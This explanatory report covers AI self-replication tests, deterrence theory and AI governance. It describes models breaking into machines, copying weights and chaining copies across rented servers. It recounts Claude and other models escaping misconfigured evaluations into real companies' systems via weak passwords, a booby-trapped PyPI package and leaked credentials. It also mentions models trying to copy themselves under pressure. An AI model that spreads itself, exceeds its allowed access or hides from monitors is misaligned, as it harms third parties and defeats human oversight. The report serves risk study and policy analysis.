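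In 2025 British government researchers turned these needs into a set of tests called RepliBench. It has 20 families of tasks, such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying computing time from a cloud company. On 11 of these, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. The models did best at obtaining computers and money but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access. The institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

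Scores on separate tasks can make the whole job look easier than it is. If a system had a 60% chance of completing each of four steps, and the chances were independent, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. It could retry after a failure, but each failed attempt might alert somebody.

### Tests of the whole sequence

Air and colleagues, at Palisade Research in California, tested whether AI models could break into a computer and copy a model onto it in one continuous task. They set up a machine running a website with a deliberate security flaw, then told a model on another machine to break in, copy a model across and start it. A run succeeded if the new copy answered questions. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, succeeded in 81%. The success rate of OpenAI's models rose from 0% to 33% between August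 2025 and March 2026. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused, as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did more than half the time. Both companies have since released stronger models, so today's best would probably succeed more often.

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, which anyone can download. But a smaller Qwen model did copy its own weights, in 33% of runs, and needed only one AI chip. Obtaining the weights is no obstacle for a model that anyone can download. In some runs the agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models, instead of copying them from the first machine.

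The researchers also rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave the smaller Qwen model, running on the first, a single instruction. It broke into the second machine, copied itself there and started the copy, which did the same to the third, and that copy to the fourth. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. This demonstration showed that the chain could work, but not how often it would. In a more systematic version with a larger Qwen model, the first break-in produced a working copy in 19% of runs, the second in 9% and the third in 6%.

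Each of these targets had one easily exploited flaw, no other defences, and an expensive AI chip, which most computers lack. The number of poorly protected machines with such chips would therefore limit the spread of such a model long before copying speed did.

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), two Anthropic researchers, suggested that small models may be months away from being able to spread across household devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. They expected a population of these models to grow slowly, with a "doubling time of days", but thought defenders would struggle to stop it because disabling any one device would leave the others running. In their tests, a small model got itself or a similar model running on eight of nine kinds of hardware. They also ran a larger model across 15 connected TV boxes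 at 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At that speed, the boxes would produce about 34,000 tokens a day, so a million-token job would take about a month.

One test of copying used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. The open model GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials. However, each device had an open port that required no login, and GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the devices were too small to run it. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026).

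Kurtzer is right that a model which stays on its own server has not replicated itself. The warning depends on a forecast, which the researchers call a rough estimate, that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. The researchers also acknowledge that the success rate is an upper bound because the port was open.

In all these tests, people told the model to spread. The evidence is mixed on whether a model would do so without being told. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which more than half the models tried to copy themselves when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of computers. The UK institute wrote that there was not yet evidence of models attempting it spontaneously. A criminal who launched an AI system as a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) would not need a model that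 tends to spread without instructions.

Companies have given autonomous replication less weight in their safety rules as models' scores on it have risen. Anthropic's policy originally made it a trigger for stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version does not. OpenAI has moved it to a research category that cannot delay a release. The Beijing red line covers systems that can copy themselves without human approval and help. The Qwen model needed no help, but it did have approval, because the researchers told it to copy itself. Whether it crosses the red line therefore depends on how one reads the clause. Its weights are already public.

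### Intrusions that went unnoticed for months

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and reached Hugging Face's internal systems. Two days later Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 of its test runs for anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents Anthropic found, and a longer assessment in September added a fourth.

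The models were doing a standard exercise in which they had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

| Model | What it entered | When | Who noticed, and when | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Third parties' systems | January 2026 | Anthropic, in August | 9 September |
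| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with the same name as the fictional target | Between April and July 2026 | Anthropic, on 24 July | 30 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A security company's database, by way of a booby-trapped software package | Between April and July 2026 | A software registry removed the package within about an hour; Anthropic found the intrusion on 24 July | 30 July |
| Internal research model | A company's web application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Between April and July 2026 | Anthropic, on 24 July | 30 July |

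The September date comes from Infosecurity Magazine. Anthropic said the earliest of the July cases dated to April, so at least one went unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks. The January case took about seven months to find. Each run involved only 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Most of the delay occurred because nobody was looking for incidents. Anthropic had a record of every run, and once it started searching, it found three incidents by the next day. This first search missed the January case because it excluded a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A filter selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no further cases as serious.

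By 30 July Anthropic had made contact with two of the three victim organisations. Neither had noticed anything, although the models had used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Opus 4.7 had gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of one company's live data.

These figures probably understate how long a real escape would go unnoticed, at least by the developer. A copy running on someone else's computer would not leave its records with Anthropic, so a search like the one in July would at best show when the copy left. The computer's owner or a cloud company would have to notice anything it did after that. However, Anthropic has since introduced monitors that can block such actions as they happen, and says these reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents.

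The Mythos 5 case also shows how much damage can happen before even a fast response. The model had uploaded its package to PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. PyPI's automatic security systems removed it in about an hour, but by then 15 outside machines had run it. One of them, a security company's scanner, had leaked its login details, which the model used to enter the company's database. The removal did not stop the model, which was preparing another package when its session ran out.

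Lack of money was an obstacle in that run. The model needed an email address to register with PyPI. It first tried to get a phone number so that it could sign up for email, but it could not find any money to pay for the number. It spent hundreds of actions on this before it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. Identity checks slowed the model considerably, but it needed only one service with weak checks to get around them.

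Other developers have had similar incidents. CNN reported one at Meta in August 2026 (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and The Indian Express reported one at Google in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). The UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

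Anthropic's four cases were intrusions, not self-sustaining replication. Each involved a single instance of Claude, which did not try to coordinate with other agents and kept working on the exercise it had been given. Anthropic also stated that Claude had not copied itself out in the three July cases. No public evidence suggests that the Meta or Google models copied themselves out either. The incidents show how late people notice an AI system in the wrong place, which matters for replication because each day of delay is more harmful when the number of copies is growing.

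### How delay multiplies copies

Suppose that one copy escapes and the number of copies doubles every three days. These figures are invented, though three days is in keeping with Zhou and Freeman's "days". After *t* days there are

2^(*t*/3) copies.

If nobody acts for 14 days, which was Mandiant's median for noticing an ordinary intrusion in 2025, the one copy has become about 25. After 30 days there are 1,024. The result depends very heavily on the doubling time:

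| Days before removal starts | Copies, doubling daily | Copies, doubling every 3 days | Copies, doubling every 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 | 5 | 1.4 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 25 | 2 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 1,024 | 4.4 |

The figure of a billion copies is unrealistic, because growth slows as suitable machines run out. If only 5,000 machines in the world were both powerful enough and badly protected, a population doubling daily would fill them in less than two weeks, and further delay would add no more copies. Even with a doubling time of three days, a delay of 12 weeks, like the one in Anthropic's records, would in theory produce 268 million copies, but in practice the system would have occupied every machine it could reach.

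Removal works only if defenders remove copies faster than the copies multiply. With a three-day doubling time, the population grows by about 26% a day, so defenders who clean up at the end of each day must remove more than 21% of all copies to shrink the population.

Defenders are more likely to be able to clear a fixed number of machines a day than a fixed percentage of them. Suppose that 20 copies escape together, that their number grows by 26% a day, and that defenders can clear 100 machines a day. The defenders can shrink the population only if it is below about 385, the size at which it grows by 100 a day. If they start on day 12, they face 320 copies and clear them all in about eight days. If they start on day 14, they face 508 copies, growing by 132 a day, and fall further behind every day. For these defenders the time to irreversible harm is just under 13 days, unless they can find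 more staff or a better method. A software update that closed the flaw on every machine at once could change this result entirely.

Defenders also have to remove every copy. If they removed 99% of 10,000 copies and then stopped, the remaining 100 would grow back to 10,000 in 20 days.

### Shutting down a rogue AI everywhere

A defender who could not find the copies one by one might try to disable the hardware or networks they use. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, RAND scientist Vermeer (2025) examined three ways the United States might attempt this alone and at short notice, and found none of them reliable.

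The most drastic way to remove an AI system that has spread would be to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse burns out electronics below. Each explosion would strongly affect only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 explosions. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and a windowless building with metal walls cuts it tenfold, so data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear states could easily mistake the explosions for an attack.

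Shutting down the internet would do less damage but would be very hard to achieve. The United States might have the best chance with the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its main servers, and nine have their headquarters in the United States. If those servers were shut down, most lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI system might not need names. Governments could also cut undersea cables and disconnect the largest exchange points, but there are more than 600 active or planned cables and over 1,000 exchanges. At best, a shutdown would contain the AI without removing it, and people would have to organise the clean-up without the internet.

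Vermeer's third option is to release other AI programs, either to occupy computers the rogue system could otherwise use or to find and delete it. He thinks this is more promising but highly speculative, partly because a program capable enough to defeat the rogue system might itself be hard to control. One advantage is that the defenders could give their program whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to rely on whatever computing power it could find on other people's devices.

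The paper deliberately considers only the worst case, in which an AI system has already spread around the world, can survive without human maintenance, and threatens human survival or the American government. It leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. It therefore gives good reason not to rely on a global off switch, but provides very little evidence about whether defenders could remove 50 copies from 50 machines.

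### The case that copies would stay few

Defenders have several advantages against a small population of rogue copies. Powerful models are large and need scarce chips, and the chips' owners are likely to notice if somebody else is using them. A copy that rents its computers needs an account and a way to pay, and the cloud company can close the account. Jeff Watkins, the chief AI officer of a consultancy, told Live Science that replicating a full language model is not like copying a small worm, and that a model as powerful as Mythos could not currently replicate itself because of the resources required. Other experts pointed out that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would create suspicious traffic. A rogue population might also become weaker relative to everyone else as companies built better chips and guarded them more carefully.

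The network traffic created by copying a model may offer only limited protection. The Qwen weights that one expert described to Live Science take up about 119 gigabytes, which a gigabit connection can carry in about 16 minutes. Someone would have to respond to an alarm within that time to stop the transfer, although a later alarm could still help them find the machine holding the copy.

Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade, told The Guardian that a rogue AI would soon be impossible to stop because it could spread its weights across thousands of machines (Landymore, *Be Fruitful and Multiply*). Palisade's own experiment does not establish this, since the AI reached three undefended machines and nobody tried to remove the copies.

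Much of the disagreement is about how capable a model can be and still fit on unmonitored hardware. In 2026 the dangerous models needed data-centre chips, and the models that fit on a TV box were slow and made mistakes when they had to combine all the steps. If small models keep improving, defenders will gradually lose the protection of scarce chips.

Where the copies run matters just as much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studied the risk of unauthorised AI agents operating inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that models at all four had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments", according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. An agent inside a company already has powerful chips at hand and doesn't have to pay for them. But the company owns the machines and can switch them off, so this kind of breach should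 be much easier to reverse than one spread over thousands of strangers' devices in many countries.

Ordinary malware gives some idea of the harder case. The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008, a month after Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it used, and still infected millions of computers. Many owners never installed the fix, and the worm remained on large numbers of machines for years. A group of companies and researchers limited the harm by blocking the internet addresses through which its operators sent it instructions. Nobody removed Conficker completely, but most of the infected machines did little damage.

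That remedy might not work on an AI system that carries its own weights, because each copy could plan its next step without outside instructions. Defenders would have to clean the machines themselves or persuade the owners to do it, country by country. Vermeer recommends arranging coordination beforehand, which would save time because governments would otherwise have to start by finding out whom to call. Governments would also have to agree on what they were dealing with. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants advised an American president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and identifying who or what was behind the attack emerged as a key need for shaping the international response.

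## Punishing an act that cannot be undone, from nuclear first use to AI

Nobody can undo a nuclear attack on a city, and countries with large arsenals cannot reliably block such attacks from each other. Since the 1950s the nuclear powers have tried to prevent these attacks almost entirely by threatening to retaliate. If the threat works, punishment can deter an irreversible act, and it might also deter some breaches of AI prohibitions that nobody would detect in time to stop.

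### Being able to strike second

To judge whether it can deter a nuclear attack, a country has to count the weapons it would have left after the enemy's first strike, which strategists call its second-strike force. Wohlstetter (1958) made this point in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, in response to the many Western commentators of the 1950s who thought that owning hydrogen bombs was enough. One of them, the journalist Richard Rovere, wrote that only an insane adventurer would attack, even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand warheads and a missile for each, and America had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombers would probably never reach their targets. Even if the Americans kept them at ten separate sites in very strong shelters, he put each one's chance of surviving at about one in a million.

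Bombers that survive an attack can retaliate only if someone makes that decision and gets the order through. They then need enough fuel to arrive, and they have to get past the enemy's fighters and missiles and destroy targets that may be sheltered or evacuated. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each of 100 bombers has an 80% chance of surviving and an 80% chance of completing each of the four later steps. The chances multiply, so about 33 bombers succeed. If a surprise attack cuts the chance of surviving to 5% and the other chances stay the same, about two succeed.

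Wohlstetter stressed that the attacker can study all the hurdles and strike when the defender is weakest. American bombers, for example, spent only about 4% of their time in the air, and many of those flights carried no bombs. He also warned against expecting any new weapon to solve the problem by itself, including the Polaris missile that the navy was developing for its submarines. Submarines turned out to be very hard to find, and several nuclear powers now rely on them for retaliation.

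A country with a secure second-strike force doesn't have to retaliate quickly. Its submarines could fire an hour or a week after the attack, and the penalty would be about as severe either way.

### Why anyone would retaliate

Retaliation could not bring back anyone killed in the first attack. It would kill millions more people, most of whom had no say in that attack, and might provoke another attack. A leader who cared only about what happened next would probably have no reason to order it. An attacker who foresaw this might expect to escape punishment, in which case the threat of retaliation would not deter them.

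Every British prime minister faces this problem on taking office, when they write a letter to the commanders of the country's missile submarines with instructions for what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Nobody else reads the letters, and officials destroy them unopened when the prime minister leaves, so an enemy can't know whether any of them has ever ordered retaliation.

The economist Thomas Schelling thought a government could make retaliation credible by giving up some of its freedom to choose. In *Arms and Influence* (1966) he discussed the American soldiers in West Berlin, who were far too few to defend the city. Their deaths in a Soviet attack would have made it almost impossible for the United States to stay out of the war. But a commitment nobody can cancel would also be carried out after a mistake. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles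 that did not exist. An automatic system might have launched a strike in response, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm.

Schelling also described "the threat that leaves something to chance" in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A government that would never deliberately start a nuclear war can still take steps that might lead to one, such as putting forces on alert in a crisis, and the other side may back down because neither side fully controls what happens next. But the threat frightens an opponent only if the danger is real, so a government that uses it also puts its own people at risk. The threat also suits a slowly worsening crisis better than a sudden all-out attack, after which someone still has to decide whether to fire back.

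The philosopher Gregory Kavka was more interested in the morality of the threat. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) he considered a case in which retaliation would be wrong, because it would kill innocent people for no benefit, but only a sincere intention to retaliate would prevent the attack. Kavka argued that forming this intention could be right, even though it seems obviously wrong to intend a wrong act, because the point of forming it is never to have to act on it. But a rational and good person could not form it, knowing that there would be no good reason to retaliate. Such a person might then have a duty to become worse, by becoming someone who really would retaliate.

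The practical objection is that leaders who have made themselves willing to kill millions do not become good again when the situation changes. They might be just as willing after a false alarm or a much smaller attack. Kavka's argument works only if the extra deterrence outweighs that risk, and nobody can measure either.

David Gauthier went further and argued in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984) that carrying out the threat could be rational. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack causes a country a loss of 100 units, that retaliating adds a loss of 10, and that the enemy will attack with a probability of 20% if it expects no retaliation and 1% if it expects retaliation. The country's expected loss is 20 (20% of 100) if it does not intend to retaliate and 1.1 (1% of 110) if it does, so it is better off intending to retaliate. Gauthier held that if adopting a plan is rational,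 so is following it, even after an attack, when retaliating adds 10 units of loss and gains nothing.

Other philosophers, including David Lewis, replied that a person can benefit from becoming someone who would act irrationally, but that the act itself is still irrational. This seems right, because by the time the country has to choose, the 1% chance has already happened and the country can only choose between losing 100 units and losing 110. Gauthier later changed his view, accepting in *Assure and Threaten* (1994) that a failed threat may not be worth carrying out, since doing so leaves the person worse off than if they had never made the threat.

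Nobody has really solved the puzzle, but nuclear deterrence may not need a solution. Even a small chance of retaliation can deter an attacker that would lose its cities. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, makes this point in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He adds that limited punishments have to be more believable, because a small chance of a small loss deters very little. Most penalties for breaking an AI rule would be limited.

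### Six conditions for punishment

Deterrence by punishment works when a would-be offender expects to end up worse off. For that expectation to be reasonable, six things have to be true:

1. Somebody sees the act, or finds evidence of it later.
2. They can establish who did it.
3. The punisher survives with enough power to impose the penalty.
4. The punisher is willing to impose it, despite the cost.
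5. The penalty can reach the offender, and hurts more than the act gains.
6. The offender chose the act, so the prospect of a penalty could have changed the decision.

How likely detection has to be depends on the size of the penalty and of the gain.

None of the six conditions requires that the act be reversible. Nuclear attacks and murders are irreversible, and both can meet all six. On the other hand, a vandal who paints a wall at night may go unpunished because nobody saw it, even though the owner can clean the wall in an hour. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) gives its own checklist of seven conditions, based on military writing about deterrence. It adds that the forbidden line must be clear to everyone, and it doesn't mention reversibility either.

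Irreversibility can still make punishment harder. An offender who can keep the gain permanently will accept a heavier penalty. The injured party also loses the milder remedy that Iklé called restoration. A government that deters nine breaches out of ten may be satisfied if it can repair the damage from the tenth, but not if the tenth is a catastrophe.

If the OECD.AI article is right that penalties cannot deter behaviours that lead to loss of human control, irreversibility alone cannot explain why. More likely explanations are that nobody would be left with the power to punish, or that nobody would have chosen the act.

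Punishment can also come long after it is too late to intervene, as with the burglar convicted after two years. This is possible only if the evidence survives, the offender stays within reach and the government keeps its power.

### Which condition fails for AI

The table applies the six conditions to four AI breaches, with a nuclear first strike for comparison.

| Condition | Nuclear first strike | Weight theft by a state | Weight theft by criminals | Accidental replication | Secret training run that brings dominance |
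|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone sees it | Yes, within minutes | Perhaps months later, or never | Likely if they sell, publish or demand money | Perhaps months later | Perhaps only when it has succeeded |
| Someone can attribute it | Usually | Often uncertain | Sometimes | Often, if investigators can identify the model | Probably, once the state uses its advantage |
| The punisher survives with its power | Yes, with a second-strike force | Usually | Yes | Yes, unless people lose control | Doubtful |
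| The punisher is willing | Likely enough to deter | Doubtful for severe penalties | Yes | Yes, against a careless developer | Doubtful if the penalty means nuclear war |
| The penalty can hurt the offender | Yes | Yes | Only within reach of the police | It can hurt the developer, but not the AI system | Doubtful |
| The offender chose the act | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Most likely to fail | Willingness | Attribution | Reach | Choice | The punisher's survival |

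A state that steals model weights has a good chance of escaping blame. Spies often stay hidden for longer than their victims keep activity logs, so a victim may discover an intrusion without being able to prove who was responsible. Mueller thinks an attacker who expects to stay hidden is very hard to deter with threats of retaliation. He was writing about sabotage, but the same applies to theft.

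Attribution sometimes succeeds, and the threat of a penalty can then still deter, even if it comes late. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies over several years. China didn't hand them over. In September 2015, as the Obama administration prepared sanctions, President Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. The security company FireEye reported the next year that known break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen sharply. The fall had begun in 2014, before the deal, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. So the threat of a penalty may have reduced the copying of files for a while, even though nobody could recover the files already copied. But a leading AI model would be worth much more than most trade secrets, and a government might accept sanctions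 to get it.

Criminals are easier to punish if the police can reach them. They usually have to sell what they steal or demand money for it, which produces evidence, and no government would risk a war by arresting them. But many operate from countries that will not extradite them. Since 2015, the FBI has offered a $3 million reward for Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian it accuses of running a network of hijacked computers that stole from bank accounts, and it has published his photograph. A thief whom the police cannot reach has little reason to fear punishment, even if the victim detects the theft within an hour.

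In accidental replication, nobody decides to commit the breach. The Claude models that broke into real companies' systems in 2026 did so because somebody had misconfigured a test, so there was no decision to intrude that a heavier penalty could have deterred. A penalty could still make developers check their test environments more carefully. The law often handles accidents this way, by punishing a careless choice such as driving with bad brakes. For AI, that would mean forbidding a step that comes before the escape.

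An offender that carries out a secret training run might become too powerful to punish. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could invent new weapons so quickly that it dominated its rivals. It might even be able to destroy a rival without suffering nuclear retaliation. A rival that detected the project only after it had succeeded could do little but protest.

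James Fearon, a political scientist whose chapter also appears in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI could remove a well-designed second-strike force. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons at the same time, in an operation of thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse in full. The defender could add decoys, move its forces at random, or hide bombs in places that no missile shield covers. Fearon points out that North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. He makes an exception for AI that could control people's minds, but thinks such AI is unlikely.

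If Fearon is right, the injured state keeps its power to punish and the problem becomes its willingness. It could threaten nuclear war if the rival used its AI to attack, and that threat would be fairly credible. A threat of nuclear war merely because the rival had finished a training run would be much harder to believe. The advantage may also be smaller than the word "dominance" suggests. As IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes, reaching superintelligence a week before a rival would not automatically bring supremacy, because what matters is the size of the gap between them. (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.)

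### Sabotage before the project succeeds

A state that expects to lose its power to punish a rival can try to stop that rival first. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on this idea. Hendrycks directs the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect that if any state makes a bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project before it "nears completion". If every major power expects this, none should think the bid worth making.

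The sabotage might begin with spying on the project and secretly corrupting its training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks, then to bombing its data centres, and finally to threatening things unrelated to AI. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks has said that one trigger should be an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without human help. The proposal also recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people. According to the proposal, the threat of sabotage would help states demand inspections of each other's projects.

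The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, or MAD, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. The two work in nearly opposite ways, since MAIM's only threat is to strike first. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, Mazarr says that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War, because nuclear peace rested on neither side being able to gain by striking first.

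Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and think it helps their case. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make MAD work, including clear attribution and weapons that survive a first strike, and find most of them missing or doubtful in MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these are requirements for retaliation. They argue that a saboteur doesn't have to survive the rival's success, because it acts beforehand, and that the fear of sabotage can deter even if nobody learns who carried it out.

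That is a fair reply, but sabotage, unlike punishment, works only if the saboteur detects the project and disables it while it can still be stopped. Once the model exists and its weights may have been copied elsewhere, bombing the data centre can no longer be relied on to remove it.

Suppose a recursion takes 120 days to produce a decisive lead. If spies need 60 days to be confident about what they are seeing, and their government needs 20 more to decide and attack, the sabotage comes 40 days before the lead becomes decisive. If the recursion takes only 14 days, the sabotage would come too late even if spies detected the recursion instantly, because the government would still need 20 days to decide and attack.

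### The dispute over early warning

MIRI argues that waiting for a recursion is waiting about as long as anyone possibly could. AI companies already use AI to speed up their research, and its share of the work grows a little at a time, so a rival could approach the line without ever obviously crossing it. A foreign government would also have to judge from spies' reports what a new model could do, although developers themselves have trouble predicting this. Inspections would help, but MIRI finds the argument for them circular. States would get inspections by threatening sabotage, and they would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. (Since MIRI favours a halt, it is not a neutral judge of schemes that would let development continue.)

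Spies might look at the wrong things. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that data centres and chip purchases are visible but may be a poor measure of progress, which also depends on better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had needed much less hardware than competing American models.

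Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give a recursion months or years to reach superintelligence, which leaves plenty of time to disrupt it. They also deny that deterrence needs an exact line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is reasonable as an account of what a rival would fear, but a recursion is harder to detect than a blackout, which its victim notices at once. A government watching a foreign laboratory has to recognize activity that looks much like ordinary research.

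Missed threats and false alarms would both be dangerous, and false alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose a country runs 20 large AI projects, one of which is a real bid for dominance. Foreign spies recognise a real bid 90% of the time and wrongly suspect an ordinary project 10% of the time. On average they would raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two in three alarms would be wrong. A government that relies on sabotage may have to act on such alarms, while one that relies on punishment can wait for better evidence, as the United States has been able to do over China's alleged nuclear test in 2020.

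### What sabotage could achieve

Even a well-timed attack might only delay the project. MIRI points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training and can restore an earlier saved version if somebody tampers with it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both kept making progress, though more slowly.

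Delay can still be enough if the saboteur can keep attacking. Suppose a project needs 100 more days and each attack sets it back by 30. If the saboteur can attack every 25 days, the project never finishes. If the saboteur needs 45 days to prepare each attack, the project makes a net 15 days of progress per attack and finishes on day 220. Hendrycks and Khoja would count that delay as a partial success, since they say MAIM can be useful by slowing a determined rival and forcing it to spend money on protection. But the developer will probably learn from each attack, so the gaps between successful ones are likely to grow.

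RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raised a different problem in a March 2025 commentary. A state loses its project whether it obeys the threat or defies it and is sabotaged, so it may feel that it has little to lose by trying. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state would also have to pay to protect its data centres and would face worse attacks if it persisted. This moves the scheme back towards punishment, because the state now risks losing more than the project.

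The RAND researchers also doubted that either country could hit the hundreds of sites involved without using nuclear weapons. They expected each side to watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", which could lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja think this describes any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that inspections and agreed escalation steps would make it less dangerous.

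The saboteur also has to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Protecting projects from hackers could make matters worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if sabotage without missiles stopped working, states could only threaten missile attacks, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

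Wildeford and Delaney mention that China could keep up more quietly by stealing the leading model. A defender of MAIM replied in the comments that theft is arguably a kind of maiming, because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft is less violent than bombing a data centre, but it leaves the dangerous model in existence and creates another copy, so it does nothing about the risk that people lose control of it.

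Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by attacking it early. The comparison is less encouraging than they suggest, because inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium after the bombing of 2025. An attack on an AI project could also lead a state to expel inspectors and hide its chips, leaving much poorer information for planning the next attack.

Some RAND researchers would rather make both countries harder to disarm. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each spreads out and protects its computers and keeps a guaranteed ability to retaliate. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over slowing AI down. This approach resembles Wohlstetter's in trying to ensure that the punisher survives, and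 it would tolerate late detection much better than MAIM does. But Mazarr's version assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so a sudden lead in many fields at once could defeat it. It also does little to stop either country from building a system that nobody can control.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres, where other governments could see a breach long before the dangerous model existed. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence, states could also commit to earlier lines with wider safety margins, but would still need inspections and the threat of sabotage to enforce them.

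## How much detection deterrence needs: a worked model

A state tempted to violate any limit on AI activity has to compare what it might gain with what it might lose. Economists and mathematicians have put this comparison into formulas, which show how often and how quickly inspectors would have to catch violators for cheating to stop being worthwhile. The formulas cannot predict whether a particular government will cheat.

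### What an offender stands to lose

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated crime as an ordinary economic choice. On his account, people commit an offence if they expect to get more out of it than out of anything else they could do with the same time and money. For someone who cares only about the average result, a penalty deters if

chance of conviction × penalty > gain.

If an offence brings in $1,000 and the courts convict one offender in four, the fine has to exceed $4,000 to deter it. If they convict only one in forty, a fine above $40,000 should deter equally well, and the government could save money on police. Real offenders don't seem to respond this way, though. Becker cited studies of seven serious crimes in the United States that found the chance of conviction usually affected the number of offences more than the severity of the punishment did. He took this as a sign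 that offenders tend to like risk.

Raising a fine also has no effect once it exceeds what the offender owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that someone with $30,000 will treat a possible bill for $100,000 the same as one for $30,000. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear power station that could do billions of dollars of damage, and spend too little on making it safe. Shavell (2005) likewise concluded that people who could not pay for the harm they might cause take up risky activities too often.

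An AI company could be in the same position. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a company worth $500 billion has a one in a thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and that $2 billion of safety work would remove the risk. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the work is well worth doing. But the company can lose at most $500 billion, so its own expected loss is only $500 million, and the threat of a lawsuit alone gives it no reason to spend the $2 billion.

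Shavell discussed several remedies, including compulsory insurance, prison sentences and safety rules that apply before any accident. Insurance improves safety only if the insurer can check how careful its customers are. Otherwise customers may become less careful, because the insurer will pay.

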